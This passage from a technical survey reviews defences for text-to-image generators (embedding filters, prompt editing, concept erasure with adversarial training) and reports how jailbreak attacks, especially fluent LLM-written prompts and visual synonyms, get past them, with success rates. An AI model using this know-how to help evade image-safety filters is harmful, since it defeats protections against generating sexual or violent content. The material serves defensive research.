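where $x$ and $x'$ come from one set and $y$ and $y'$ from the other. A value of 0 means that the measure finds no difference. Between harmless prompts and those with injected symbols, which is what Qi and colleagues call the output of optimisers such as MMA-Diffusion, the discrepancy was 0.993. Between harmless prompts and those that rely on word substitution, it was 0.496. Attacks in natural language are thus much closer to harmless prompts, as one would expect, and a measure of average distance does not reveal how many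 individual prompts overlap.

The filter itself is a small neural network with three layers. It takes the 768 numbers at the end marker and outputs a probability $p$ that the prompt is safe. Qi and colleagues collected 9,275 harmless captions, 8,585 word-substitution prompts and 2,000 prompts from MMA-Diffusion, and trained the network on about 80% of them with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{i \in \text{safe}} \log p_i - \frac{1}{N_{\text{adv}}}\sum_{i \in \text{adv}} \log(1 - p_i)$$

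Dividing by each group's size gives harmless and adversarial prompts equal influence, however many there are of each. A prompt that scores 0.5 or less counts as unsafe.

SafeGuider's reported attack success rates are 1.34% to 5.48% for word substitution and 0.01% to 1.12% for injected symbols, including tests on prompt collections not used in training. On the same prompts, GuardT2I let through 6.50% to 33.68% of those with word substitutions and 0.82% to 17.70% of those with injected symbols. The 0.01% figure, for Ring-A-Bell, must mean that no prompts succeeded, because the other results for its sexual prompts fit a set of 243, in which one successful prompt would give a rate of 0.41%.

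For SafeGuider and other external filters, Qi and colleagues report bypass rates, counting an attack as successful if the prompt passes the filter. For internal defences, they count only prompts that produce an image flagged by a detector. This difference, if anything, favours the internal defences in the tables, since a prompt that passes a filter may still produce a harmless image. The abstract's maximum of 5.48% applies to Stable Diffusion 1.4. On FLUX.1, a newer generator with two text encoders, 6.44% of the sexual I2P prompts passed the filter.

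SafeGuider also did well against an adaptive attack. Qi and colleagues adapted MMA-Diffusion as Yang and colleagues had, and found the same trade-off between passing the filter and producing a prohibited image. At most 1.84% of attempts did both. Even when the program optimised only for evasion, 7.34% of the prompts passed, and about one in eight of those produced nudity.

### AEIOU: looking inside the encoder

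Wang and colleagues argue that the final embedding is the wrong place to look for harmful content. A text encoder consists of layers, each with several attention heads that extract different information from the prompt. CLIP, for example, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The encoder mixes the outputs of all the heads into one embedding, so a harmful element that only a few heads represent clearly can get lost. In their example, two sentences about a woman on a beach differ in one word and have similar embeddings, although only one asks for nudity.

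Their filter, AEIOU, therefore works on the 144 heads separately. For each head it finds the direction that best separates harmful from harmless prompts:

$$u = S_w^{-1}(\mu_m - \mu_b)$$

Here $\mu_m$ and $\mu_b$ are the average outputs for harmful and harmless prompts, and $S_w$ measures how much prompts vary within each group. Suppose the averages differ by 2 in each of two features, but the variation within the groups is 1 in one feature and 4 in the other. Then $u = (2, 0.5)$, so the steadier feature counts four times as much. For a new prompt, AEIOU measures how far the output $c$ of each head lies along that head's direction, and averages the result over all $L$ layers and $H$ heads:

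$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\langle c^{l,h}, u^{l,h} \rangle}{\lVert u^{l,h} \rVert}$$

On more than 30,000 test prompts, AEIOU caught 98.3% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocked 0.85% of the harmless ones. It took less than a millisecond per prompt, compared with 352 milliseconds for GuardT2I. A version trained without adversarial prompts did almost as well (98.3% and 0.87%), which supports the idea that optimised prompts have the same meaning inside the encoder as explicit ones.

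It is less clear whether this confirms the argument against using the final embedding. Wang and colleagues show harmful and harmless prompts overlapping on a two-dimensional map, but prompts that overlap in two dimensions can be easy to separate in 768. SafeGuider separates them using CLIP's end marker, the same position that CLIP's pooled embedding comes from, and AEIOU's tests did not include SafeGuider. Wang and colleagues provide better support with a test that used one layer at a time. In CLIP, the middle layers were more accurate than the last ones, so some information seems to fade before the output.

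In the adaptive tests, the word-substitution attack SneakyPrompt never succeeded against AEIOU. An adapted version of MMA-Diffusion, which had its own copy of the text encoder, succeeded on 28 of 100 targets by human judgement. Wang and colleagues then added 25 of the successful prompts to the training data, gave each the weight of 50 ordinary prompts, and repeated the attack. Its success rate fell to 6%. When the filter was combined with a concept-erased generator, the rate was zero even before this retraining. A provider can evidently repair this kind of filter quickly once it has examples of an attack, although an attacker can then start again.

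The very high accuracy of both SafeGuider and AEIOU may partly reflect the choice of prompts. Their harmless examples are mainly photo captions, while many of the harmful ones were written by people for image generators and include artists' names and lists of stylistic terms. A classifier can learn to tell these styles apart without learning much about harm. SafeGuider flagged 98.6% of the non-sexual I2P prompts and AEIOU at least 96.5% of all I2P prompts, yet JailbreakDiffBench's annotators judged more than a third of I2P harmless. AEIOU also detected 91.7% of harmful prompts after training on only ten examples, with a false positive rate of 2.8%. This might be because the encoder represents harmful content clearly, or because the two collections are easy to tell apart. Tests on ordinary users' prompts would show which explanation is right, but neither paper reports any.

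### InGuard: newer encoders and harder harmless prompts

Many generators released since 2025 use a full language model as their text encoder instead of CLIP. *InGuard*, from a team at Alibaba, applies embedding classification to five such systems, including Qwen-Image and FLUX.2. It averages the embeddings of all the tokens in the prompt and passes the result to a small network, which grades sexual content and gore on a scale from 0 to 5 and checks separately for five copyrighted characters, such as Elsa and SpongeBob. Because the encoder's output already represents the text's meaning, the network needs only 6 to 16 million parameters, while the two separate text classifiers in the comparison have 182 and 282 million.

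The test prompts are more demanding than photo captions. The Alibaba team had a vision-language model describe real pictures, both harmful and harmless, so the two kinds of prompt have much the same style. Some of the harmless prompts are deliberately close to the boundary, such as descriptions of characters that only resemble a protected one. On these prompts the false alarm rate was between 3.8% and 6.6%, several times the rates reported for SafeGuider and AEIOU but still lower than the 8.0% and 13.1% for the separate text classifiers.

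With all its components active, including a check of the half-finished image, InGuard produced safe outcomes for 97.9% to 98.8% of requests, slightly better than the 97.0% to 98.8% achieved by a conventional pair of prompt and image filters. It improved mainly on the treatment of harmless requests, blocking or noticeably altering 2.6% to 4.5% of them, compared with 9.3% to 10.6% for the conventional filters. The two systems did not run at matched thresholds, which may account for some of the difference.

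### Editing a prompt instead of refusing it

These disturbance rates are lower partly because InGuard does not refuse every suspicious prompt. A defence that works with embeddings can instead try to remove the harmful part of a request and let the model draw the rest.

SafeGuider, by Qi and colleagues, makes an unsafe prompt safer by deleting words. It first removes each token in turn and records how much safer the prompt becomes, to identify the tokens that make it most unsafe. A beam search then tries combinations of deletions, keeping the six most promising versions at each step, for up to 25 steps. It looks for a version with a safety score of at least 0.8 whose embedding at the end marker still has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original. The generator then makes an image from the shortened prompt.

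Harmless prompts that the classifier flags by mistake go through the same process, so the user still gets an image. For harmful prompts, editing is less thorough than refusal. On the sexual I2P prompts, refusing everything that SafeGuider flagged would have let only 5.48% through to the generator, while editing removed 83.33% of the nudity that a detector found in the original model's images. On average, the search added about 12 seconds per prompt to a generation time of 65 seconds.

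Deletion works best when only a few words make a prompt prohibited. Wang and colleagues found this to be the case for explicit requests, where removing the tokens that AEIOU identified cut the number of prohibited images from 87 to 5 out of 100. Deletion is less promising when the prohibited meaning comes from the whole description, because there may be no small set of words to remove.

*InGuard* edits the embedding and leaves the text alone. It encodes up to 34 terms for prohibited subjects, in English and Chinese, and treats their embeddings as the columns of a matrix $C$. The matrix

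$$P_C = C(C^{T}C)^{-1}C^{T}$$

extracts the part of any embedding that lies along these directions, so multiplying by $I - P_C$ removes it. To decide which words to change, InGuard replaces each word in turn, encodes the prompt again and measures how much of the result lies outside the prohibited directions. If that amount is unusually large, the missing word was probably one of the harmful ones. InGuard then blends the word's original embedding $p_i$ with a cleaned version $\hat{p}_i$:

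$$\tilde{p}_i = (1 - \gamma_i)\,p_i + \gamma_i\,\hat{p}_i$$

The weight $\gamma_i$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the word becomes more suspicious. An earlier method, SAFREE, used a sharp cut-off, which left borderline words either untouched or fully erased. Depending on the generator, InGuard's edits turned 29.9% to 67.6% of unsafe images into safe ones, compared with 21.4% to 58.2% for SAFREE's. Even in the best case, about a third of the images stayed unsafe, and InGuard relies on its later check to stop them.

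These modest results fit other evidence that recognising a harmful direction in an embedding is easier than removing the harm. *Keep It CALM* (2026) reports that projecting out a general "unsafe" direction changes harmful embeddings more than harmless ones, in CLIP and in two other encoders. *No Safe Dose* (2026) computed such a direction from 400 unsafe and 400 safe prompts, but removing it during generation did not make the images safer. The share of unsafe images was 15.58% before and 16.82% after, a difference within the margin of error, and removing a random direction had no effect either. A partial explanation, from *DTVI* (2026), is that encoding spreads harmful meaning across the whole sequence of embeddings, so a defence has to alter all of them. For the same reason, a classifier can work from the summary at the end marker alone, while the generator draws on all 77 positions.

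A system can also have a language model rewrite the prompt as text. Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *SPOT*, start from a simple limit on what any such intervention can achieve. Let $u(G^* \mid c)$ be the expected harmfulness, between 0 and 1, of the images that the original generator $G^*$ makes from prompt $c$, and let $G$ be the system with the safeguard. Then

$$u(G \mid c) \geq u(G^* \mid c) - \text{TV}(G, G^*)$$

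where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two systems assign to any set of images. If a prompt leads to a harmful image 60% of the time and the provider wants 5%, the distribution of images has to shift by at least 0.55. No edit can make a harmful prompt safe and leave its pictures as they were. A harmless prompt, on the other hand, needs no change at all, so a good system intervenes only where the risk is high.

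SPOT has a language model propose several rewordings of a prompt and picks the one that best combines low estimated risk with closeness to the original. It then generates an image, has a vision-language model check it, and starts again if the image fails. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this lowered the average harmfulness score for I2P prompts from 0.36 to 0.06, compared with 0.09 for GuardT2I. The quality of images from harmless captions hardly changed, with an FID of 32.46 against 32.34 without a safeguard. With GuardT2I, the FID rose to 38.71. Since GuardT2I does not alter the images it permits, the rise suggests that it blocked many harmless captions. However, SPOT returns the last image even when no attempt passes the check, so a provider would need to add a refusal for those cases.

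### Fluent prompts with nothing to mismatch

GuardT2I's main check detects a gap between a prompt's wording and its meaning, but an LLM-written prompt may not have one. If the prompt fully describes an objectionable scene in innocent terms, a good translator will reproduce that description, the similarity will be high, and none of the 25 listed words will appear. A better translator would not help, because its output would match the prompt even more closely. The conflict that weakened the adaptive attack also disappears, since the attacker no longer needs the text and the embedding to differ in meaning.

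Neither Yang and colleagues nor Qi and colleagues tested prompts that they describe as LLM-written, but the GuardT2I paper contains one example of the problem. A prompt for a fake news picture of Donald Trump passed both checks because its translation was close to the original and contained no listed word. Yang and colleagues suggest adding his name to the list. That would stop this prompt, but it would also block harmless pictures of him, and a list of names has the same gaps as any other word list.

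The human-written prompts in I2P are the closest match in GuardT2I's test data to jailbreak prompts written by language models, because both are readable and mostly avoid explicit terms. At a threshold that blocks 5% of harmless prompts, 26.4% of the sexual I2P prompts evaded GuardT2I and produced a prohibited image, compared with between 3.16% and 10.20% for the four automatic attacks. The filter is weaker against natural language, and a capable language model can write more carefully than the people whose prompts ended up in I2P.

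SafeGuider and AEIOU do not compare text with embedding, so they do not share this weakness. They catch a fluent prompt only if its embedding falls on the harmful side of a boundary learned from examples. SafeGuider's training data includes thousands of prompts that rely on euphemism and implication, which should help. But the measured distance between such prompts and harmless ones was only half that for optimised strings, and prompts that a language model writes to sound innocent may be closer still. None of the five attacks in AEIOU's tests is described as using a language model to rewrite the whole request.

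*InGuard* comes closest to a test on jailbreak prompts written by language models, since a vision-language model wrote its test prompts in fluent prose. But those prompts describe their subjects openly, and the paper leaves robustness to adversarial rewriting for future work. The most direct evidence comes from an attack paper, *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* (2025). It found that a text-embedding filter caught unreadable optimised prompts more easily than the original requests, while LLM-written prompts typically passed safety filters two to three times as often as the originals.

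The premise behind all these filters is also weaker than it appears. The embedding must contain enough information for the generator to draw the prohibited picture, but it need not resemble the embedding of an explicit request, because harmless parts can combine into an objectionable scene. However, JailbreakDiffBench showed that indirect descriptions often fail to produce the intended picture. Newer encoders probably capture implied meaning better, which gives an embedding filter more to detect but also gives attackers images closer to what they intended.

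Even a filter that read the embedding perfectly could not always predict whether an image would be unsafe, because each image starts from random noise. When *No Safe Dose* generated 16 images from each of 256 prompts, 57% of the prompts never gave an unsafe image, 2% always did, and about 40% did so only some of the time. For that last group, a filter that sees only the prompt must either block some harmless images or let some harmful ones through. Some newer defences therefore wait until generation has begun. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) describes a detector that uses signals the generator already computes while the text steers the image, and it needs no attack examples to set up. InGuard checks the image after 44% to 50% of the denoising steps, with an F1 score at most 1.71 percentage points lower than that of a check on the finished image.

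## Adversarial training of the image model: AdvUnlearn and its successors

A prompt filter has to judge a request before the image exists. Concept erasure, which removes a subject from the model itself, would make that judgement unnecessary if it worked perfectly, but attackers have repeatedly brought erased subjects back. Adversarial training tries to prevent this by attacking the model during training and adjusting its weights to resist each attack.

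### Why erased subjects come back

Much of this research builds on ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), a method from 2023. A diffusion model normally exaggerates the difference that the text makes to its noise estimate. ESD trains a copy of the model to do the opposite for one prompt $c_e$, such as "nudity". The copy learns to produce the estimate

$$\epsilon_0(z_t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_0(z_t, c_e) - \epsilon_0(z_t)]$$

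where $\epsilon_0$ is the original model's noise estimate, $z_t$ is the latent and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose one number in the estimate is 0.2 without text and 0.5 with the word "nudity". With $\eta = 1$ the target is −0.1, so the copy moves as far away from the subject as the original moved toward it. The training loss, $L_{\text{ESD}}(\theta, c_e)$, is the average squared distance between the copy's estimate and this target.

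*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which ESD had erased nudity. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that optimises a few extra tokens against the model it targets, the erased model still produced nudity in 73.24% of cases. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.05% under the same attack and 20.42% for the test prompts without an attack.

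Li and colleagues blame the habit of erasing a subject through a single word. They prove that a successful erasure must change the model's estimate for the erased prompt by at least

$$\left(\sqrt{\Delta} - \sqrt{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $\Delta$ is the squared distance between the original estimate and the target, and $\delta$ is the loss that remains after training. With $\Delta = 9$ and $\delta = 1$, the squared change is at least 4. But the guarantee covers only the prompt used in training. When they erased "nudity" with ESD, the estimates for "nudity" and "naked" moved a long way, while those for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" changed little. A prompt that approaches the subject through those other words can therefore still draw on what the model learned.

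### How AdvUnlearn trains against attacks

AdvUnlearn, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, combines ESD with adversarial training, which had already made image classifiers harder to fool. It alternates between an attack and a repair for 1,000 rounds.

The attack is the inner problem. It looks for the change to the prompt that best revives the erased subject:

$$c^* = \arg\min_{c' \text{ near } c_e} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c') - \epsilon_0(z_t, c_e) \rVert^2$$

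Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the estimate of the model being trained. The smaller the distance, the more closely that model's response to $c'$ matches the original model's response to the plain prohibited word. AdvUnlearn puts an adjustable embedding in front of the prompt, starts it at random values and optimizes it with 30 steps of gradient descent. Because AdvUnlearn adjusts the embedding's values directly, the prefix need not correspond to any real word.

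The repair is the outer problem. It updates the weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{ESD}}(\theta, c^*) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \tilde{c}) - \epsilon_0(z_t, \tilde{c}) \rVert^2$$

The first term erases the attacked prompt $c^*$ instead of the plain word. The second preserves ordinary images by penalising the model when its estimate for a harmless prompt $\tilde{c}$ differs from the original model's. Each round uses five harmless prompts from a set of 243, all of the form "a photo of" followed by a type of object. For nudity, the weight $\gamma$ is 0.3.

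A language model had first removed candidates likely to lead to nude images. Without this filtering, attacks succeeded in 38.03% of cases instead of 21.13%, probably because the second term preserved some of what the first was meant to erase.

### What each part contributes

Zhang and colleagues built the method in stages, and their results show why each addition was necessary. In the table, "image network" means the part of the model that removes noise.

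| Training | Part trained | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | – | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Image network | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with attacks in training | Image network | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | Image network | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |
| AdvUnlearn, one-step attack | Text encoder | 28.87% | 19.92 |

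Plain adversarial training made the model harder to attack but badly damaged its ordinary images. Adding the retained prompts repaired most of the damage but also removed most of the robustness. The trade-off became attractive only when Zhang and colleagues trained the text encoder instead of the image network.

ESD applied to the text encoder had the lowest attack success rate of all, without any adversarial training, although its images were too poor to be useful. Much of AdvUnlearn's robustness may therefore come from training the text encoder. Separating this effect from that of adversarial training would require training the encoder with the retained prompts but without the attacks.

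Developers can also adjust the trade-off between resisting attacks and following harmless prompts by changing $\gamma$. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the attack success rate from 13.18% to 36.63% and the CLIP score from 0.282 to 0.300. The standard version of AdvUnlearn scored 0.290, compared with 0.311 for the original model, so its images follow harmless prompts less closely.

Such averages may understate the loss. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that FID and CLIP scores miss significant losses in how faithfully safety-tuned models follow harmless prompts.

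The 30 attack steps make training slow. One round took 78.57 seconds on a single graphics card, or about 22 hours for all 1,000 rounds. The one-step variant replaces the 30 small steps with a single larger one:

$$\delta = \delta_0 - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_\delta L_{\text{atk}}(\theta, c + \delta_0)\right)$$

The prefix $\delta_0$ is random, $L_{\text{atk}}$ is the distance the attack minimises, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction in which each number should change. A round then took 12.13 seconds, and the whole training took a little over three hours. If the test set had 142 prompts, which fits most of the percentages, the two success rates correspond to 30 and 41 successes. With so few prompts, some of the difference between the variants could be due to chance.

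AdvUnlearn did better on narrower subjects. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time for Van Gogh's style and 6% for churches, compared with 36% and 60% for ESD. Training only the first layer of the encoder was enough for styles and objects, while nudity required training many more. Many descriptions that never mention nudity can produce a nude figure, whereas churches usually appear because the prompt asks for them.

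### Moving the encoder to other models

Because AdvUnlearn changes only the text encoder, a developer can plug the trained encoder into another compatible model. In the closely related Stable Diffusion 1.5, this reduced the attack success rate from 95.74% to 16.20%. The rate fell less in two models that users had customised, from 83.10% to 42.96% in Protogen and from 90.14% to 61.27% in DreamShaper. The encoder therefore needs to be tested again in each new model, even if it worked well in another.

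Zhang and colleagues also tried an attack called CCE, which inserts a learned embedding into the prompt instead of words. It succeeded in 39.44% of cases for nudity and in 24% to 48% for styles and objects. Two other attacks, which were limited to real tokens, succeeded in only 3.52% and 5.63% of cases for nudity. Someone who can only type prompts into a website cannot supply an embedding, so CCE mainly concerns models that people run themselves. Those people can easily remove the defence anyway, because the original text encoder is public.

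R.A.C.E. and Receler, which appeared at about the same time as AdvUnlearn, also use adversarial training but act on the image network. Receler adds small trainable modules, called erasers, to that network. In tests by Li and colleagues, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against Receler in 64.79% of cases, the same rate as against AdvUnlearn's image-network version.

### Fluent prompts against a model trained on prefixes

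AdvUnlearn trains against a short prefix added to a prompt that still names the erased subject. In one respect this is harsher than any real attack, because the prefix can take values that no word has. But the training covers only variations close to an explicit prompt. A language model can rewrite the whole sentence without naming the subject, and the result may be very different from the prompts covered in training.

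The form of the attack used in training affected how robust the model became. The final attack success rate was 36.63% when Zhang and colleagues replaced the prompt with the adjustable embedding and 45.07% when they added the embedding to the prompt's own numbers, so robustness to one kind of change evidently does not guarantee robustness to another.

Two studies tested AdvUnlearn on fluent prompts. *AEGIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose method is unrelated to the AEGIS of Li and colleagues, used "visual synonyms", which are harmless descriptions of things that look like the prohibited subject. A language model probably wrote these prompts, since they came from the perception-guided jailbreak (PGJ in *JailbreakDiffBench*). *AutoPrompt* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a specially trained language model to write readable additions to prompts.

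The table gives the success rates for nudity. The first three columns of figures come from Huang and colleagues and the last two from Liu and colleagues.

| Defence | MMA-Diffusion (optimised) | Ring-A-Bell (optimised) | Visual synonyms (fluent) | P4D (optimised) | AutoPrompt (LLM-written) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 94% | 98% | – | – |
| ESD | 58% | 96% | 80% | 41.5% | 61.5% |
| Receler | 32% | 4% | 20% | 41.5% | 36.5% |
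| AdvUnlearn | 8% | 1% | 17% | 9.5% | 30.5% |

AdvUnlearn was the most robust of the three methods in every column, but it was clearly weaker against fluent prompts than against optimised ones, which fits the concern about prefixes. Adversarial training still helped against prompts unlike those used in training, since visual synonyms succeeded against AdvUnlearn about a fifth as often as against ESD.

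Liu and colleagues tested only prompts that had failed to produce a prohibited image from the defended model, so even a modest success rate means that the attack added something. Every prompt also had to pass a filter for banned words, which lowers the success rates of optimised attacks whose strings contain them. The language model accounts for only part of the attack's success. Against AdvUnlearn, adding one fixed, ordinary English phrase to every prompt, with no text from the language model, succeeded in 19.5% of cases. The language model's text without that phrase succeeded in 2%, and the two together in 30.5%.

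For violence, the LLM-written prompts succeeded against AdvUnlearn in 65.98% of cases, but P4D was nearly as effective, at 60.82%. Zhang and colleagues had tested AdvUnlearn on nudity, styles and objects, but not on violence.

Both studies of nudity relied on NudeNet, which can mistake bare shoulders for nudity. This may partly explain why visual synonyms succeeded in 98% of cases on the unprotected model, while PGJ succeeded in at most 6% in *JailbreakDiffBench*. That benchmark also used filters and covered many kinds of harm.

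### A better target for erasure

Li and colleagues keep AdvUnlearn's attack but change what the model learns to avoid. Their AEGIS, from February 2026, replaces the single word in the erasure target with an embedding $c'$ near the centre of the whole concept. It finds this embedding by reducing

$$\lVert \epsilon_0(z_t, c') - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_e) \rVert^2 + \lVert \epsilon_0(z_t, c') - \epsilon_0(z_t, c_e) \rVert^2$$

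so that the original model's response to $c'$ is close to both the current and the original responses to the prohibited word. Pushing the model away from this point also affects related words that ESD leaves almost untouched. Adding the new target to ESD lowered the attack success rate from 76.05% to 26.06%, even without attacks in training.

AEGIS uses no retained prompts. It protects ordinary images by keeping the weights $\theta$ close to their original values $\theta_0$, but this aim can conflict with the erasure. Let $g_e$ be the gradient of the erasure loss and $g_r = \theta - \theta_0$ that of the penalty for changing the weights. When the two point in opposing directions, AEGIS uses the combined gradient

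$$\hat{g} = g_e - \omega\,\frac{\langle g_e, g_r \rangle}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

With $g_e = (3, -1)$, $g_r = (0, 2)$ and $\omega = 1$, the result is $(3, 0)$. The update still erases along the first weight but no longer pushes the second one further from its original value. AEGIS adjusts $\omega$ during training, keeping it small early on so that erasure comes first.

Against AEGIS on Stable Diffusion 1.4, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 8.45% of cases and P4D in 12.06%, with an FID of 17.43. Li and colleagues' comparison with AdvUnlearn is misleading because it pairs the 64.79% attack success rate of AdvUnlearn's image-network version with the 19.34 FID of its text-encoder version. AEGIS still beats the text-encoder version, against which UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 21.13% of cases and P4D in 19.72%. Since AEGIS trains the image network, its results weaken the case that only the text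 encoder can be made robust without losing too much image quality.

### TEA: training the encoder in seconds

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, August 2026) again trains the text encoder, but without attack prompts. The encoder learns to make explicit prompts indistinguishable from harmless ones. GPT-5.3 Instant wrote 50 explicit prompts and, for each, five harmless versions that kept much of the scene but removed the nudity.

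A small network, the discriminator, looks at the embedding of each token and estimates the probability $D(h)$ that it came from an explicit prompt. The encoder then changes to fool it, with the loss

$$L = \lambda_{\text{adv}} \cdot \text{mean}\left[-\log(1 - D(h^c))\right] + \lambda_{\text{pres}} \cdot \text{mean}\left[1 - \cos(h^a, h^a_0)\right]$$

where $h^c$ is a token's embedding in an explicit prompt, $h^a$ is one in a harmless prompt, and $h^a_0$ is the same harmless token in the original encoder. If the discriminator is 90% sure that a token is from an explicit prompt, the first part of the loss is 2.3. If it can only guess, the loss is 0.69. The second part keeps harmless prompts where they were.

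The method has a mathematical justification. Let $R_c$ be the probability that an explicit prompt produces the erased subject after training, and $R_n$ the same probability for a harmless prompt. Then

$$R_c \leq R_n + D_{\max}$$

where $D_{\max}$ is the largest gap that any classifier in a suitable class can achieve between the share of explicit embeddings it flags and the share of harmless ones. If harmless prompts produce nudity 1% of the time and no classifier achieves a gap of more than 6 percentage points, explicit prompts can produce it at most 7% of the time. The bound holds for prompts drawn from the same distribution as the explicit ones, though. It gives no guarantee for a fluent prompt that reaches the subject another way.

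Farashah and colleagues align every token, not just the explicit words, because the encoder spreads a word's meaning to other positions. When they aligned only the explicit words, MMA-Diffusion's success rate rose from 1.20% to 28.30%.

Across prompts from MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and P4D, the average attack success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 1.14% with TEA and 1.38% with AdvUnlearn. The difference is a handful of prompts, and AdvUnlearn did better on P4D. TEA's main advantages are quality and training time. Its CLIP score was 30.72, against 29.17 for AdvUnlearn and 31.45 for the original model, and training took about 5 seconds instead of 15 hours.

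AdvUnlearn's 1.38% here is far below the 21.13% in its own paper, mainly because this test used ready-made prompts, whereas the paper used UnlearnDiffAtk, which optimises each prompt against the defended model. Farashah and colleagues also ran attacks that optimise prompts in this way, and TEA had the lowest attack success rates of the methods they compared.

The methods also differed in quality in a test on celebrities. With one person erased, only 70.8% of AdvUnlearn's pictures of that person contained a detectable face, compared with at least 96.8% of TEA's. TEA therefore usually drew someone else instead of leaving out the face.

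TEA also works on newer generators. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 it reduced the average success rate from 42.79% to 7.49%. When Farashah and colleagues put two of the trained encoders into FLUX.1-dev without further training, the rate fell from 66.24% to 24.51%. Many of the remaining "successes" showed clothed people whose shoulders or midriffs had triggered NudeNet. The safety model LlavaGuard flagged far fewer of the images: 0.30% for MMA-Diffusion, 0.83% for P4D and 16.46% for Ring-A-Bell. The true rates probably lie between the NudeNet and LlavaGuard figures, since LlavaGuard caught fewer than half of the harmful images in *JailbreakDiffBench*.

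TEA's effectiveness against jailbreak prompts written by LLMs is still uncertain. It removed more than 99% of the nudity that NudeNet detected in images generated from I2P's human-written prompts. Some of the attack prompts in the Stable Diffusion 3.5 test are readable sentences, but they explicitly mention nudity, as TEA's training prompts do.

### Stopping the subject as it forms

Huang and colleagues designed AEGIS (July 2026) specifically for fluent prompts. It acts only while the model is making a picture, and trains neither the encoder nor the image network. The researchers compared the network's internal state for visual synonyms with its state for an openly violent or nude prompt, the anchor. Early in denoising, the states for visual synonyms resembled those for harmless prompts. In the middle steps they moved toward the anchor, so a defence that works only on the text can miss these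 prompts.

To find where this happens, Huang and colleagues measured how closely each attention head's output matched its output for the anchor, then fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. About 10% of the heads accounted for nearly 70% of the total importance. As a check, they took the 100 strongest responses of the five most important heads for nudity. All 100 came from unsafe images, compared with nine for five random heads.

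During generation, AEGIS pushes the output $v$ of each selected head away from the anchor's direction $\hat{a}$:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v - \alpha\,\omega\,\lVert v \rVert\,\hat{a}, \qquad \omega = \min\left(1, \max\left(0, \frac{\cos(v, \hat{a})}{\beta}\right)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the overall strength and $\omega$ makes the push depend on the similarity. If $\beta$ is 0.4, a head with a similarity of 0.1 gets a quarter of the full push, and one with 0.4 or more gets the full push. A head whose output does not resemble the anchor stays unchanged. This should leave intact harmless pictures that only superficially resemble the suppressed concept, such as ketchup in a model that suppresses blood.

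On Stable Diffusion 1.4 with AEGIS, visual synonyms succeeded in 3% of cases for nudity and 0% for violence. Their success rate for nudity was 17% against AdvUnlearn and 37% against SafeGuider, the embedding filter. Ring-A-Bell, an attack that was not used in training AEGIS, succeeded against it in 9% of cases for nudity and 3% for violence. The nudity version of AEGIS lowered the CLIP score for harmless captions only from 30.85 to 30.21, while AdvUnlearn lowered it to 28.80.

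These are the best results on fluent prompts among the methods compared, but Huang and colleagues selected the heads using other visual synonyms. The method also needs an anchor for each prohibited subject and a new search for each generator. It suits subjects with a recognisable appearance, such as blood or nudity, better than forged documents or misleading news pictures, which may look ordinary.

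### PromptSafe: a defensive prefix

AdvUnlearn trains a model to withstand a harmful prefix. *PromptSafe* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead learns a protective prefix, which it places before the user's prompt, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Jing, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts into safe ones with a similar meaning and kept 572 pairs whose safe version passed an image check.

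Let $\epsilon^m$ and $\epsilon^s$ be the model's noise estimates for the harmful and safe versions, and $\tilde{\epsilon}^m$ and $\tilde{\epsilon}^s$ the estimates with the protective prefix added. Training reduces

$$\lambda \max\left(0, \lVert \tilde{\epsilon}^m - \epsilon^s \rVert^2 - \lVert \tilde{\epsilon}^m - \epsilon^m \rVert^2 + M\right) + (1 - \lambda)\,\lVert \tilde{\epsilon}^s - \epsilon^s \rVert^2$$

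averaged over the pairs. The first part requires the protected harmful prompt to be closer to its safe version than to the original, by a margin $M$. If the squared distances are 0.3 and 0.9 and the margin is 0.5, the loss is zero. The second part stops the prefix from changing safe prompts.

A separate classifier, the gate, estimates how harmful each prompt is and scales the prefix accordingly. Without the gate, the CLIP score on the sexual-content test dropped from 26.34 to 22.55.

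PromptSafe lowered the share of unsafe images from 38.19% to 2.36%, averaged over sexual, violent, political and disturbing prompts, and took no longer per image than the unprotected model. On 200 prompts from two published jailbreak methods, it reduced the unsafe share from 13.75% to 1.25% for one method and from 8.40% to 0.42% for the other. Both attacks produced few unsafe images even without PromptSafe, so these results are limited evidence of robustness.

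Jing and colleagues also attacked the gate by altering the prompt's embedding, which raised the unsafe share from 6.25% to 11.00% in the version they used for this test. An attacker who makes a prompt look harmless to the gate weakens the whole defence, and LLM-written jailbreak prompts are designed to look harmless.

### Training a filter on generated attacks

Adversarial training also works for filters. A developer generates prompts that get past the filter, adds them to its training data with the correct labels, and retrains it. This takes much less compute than retraining the image model.

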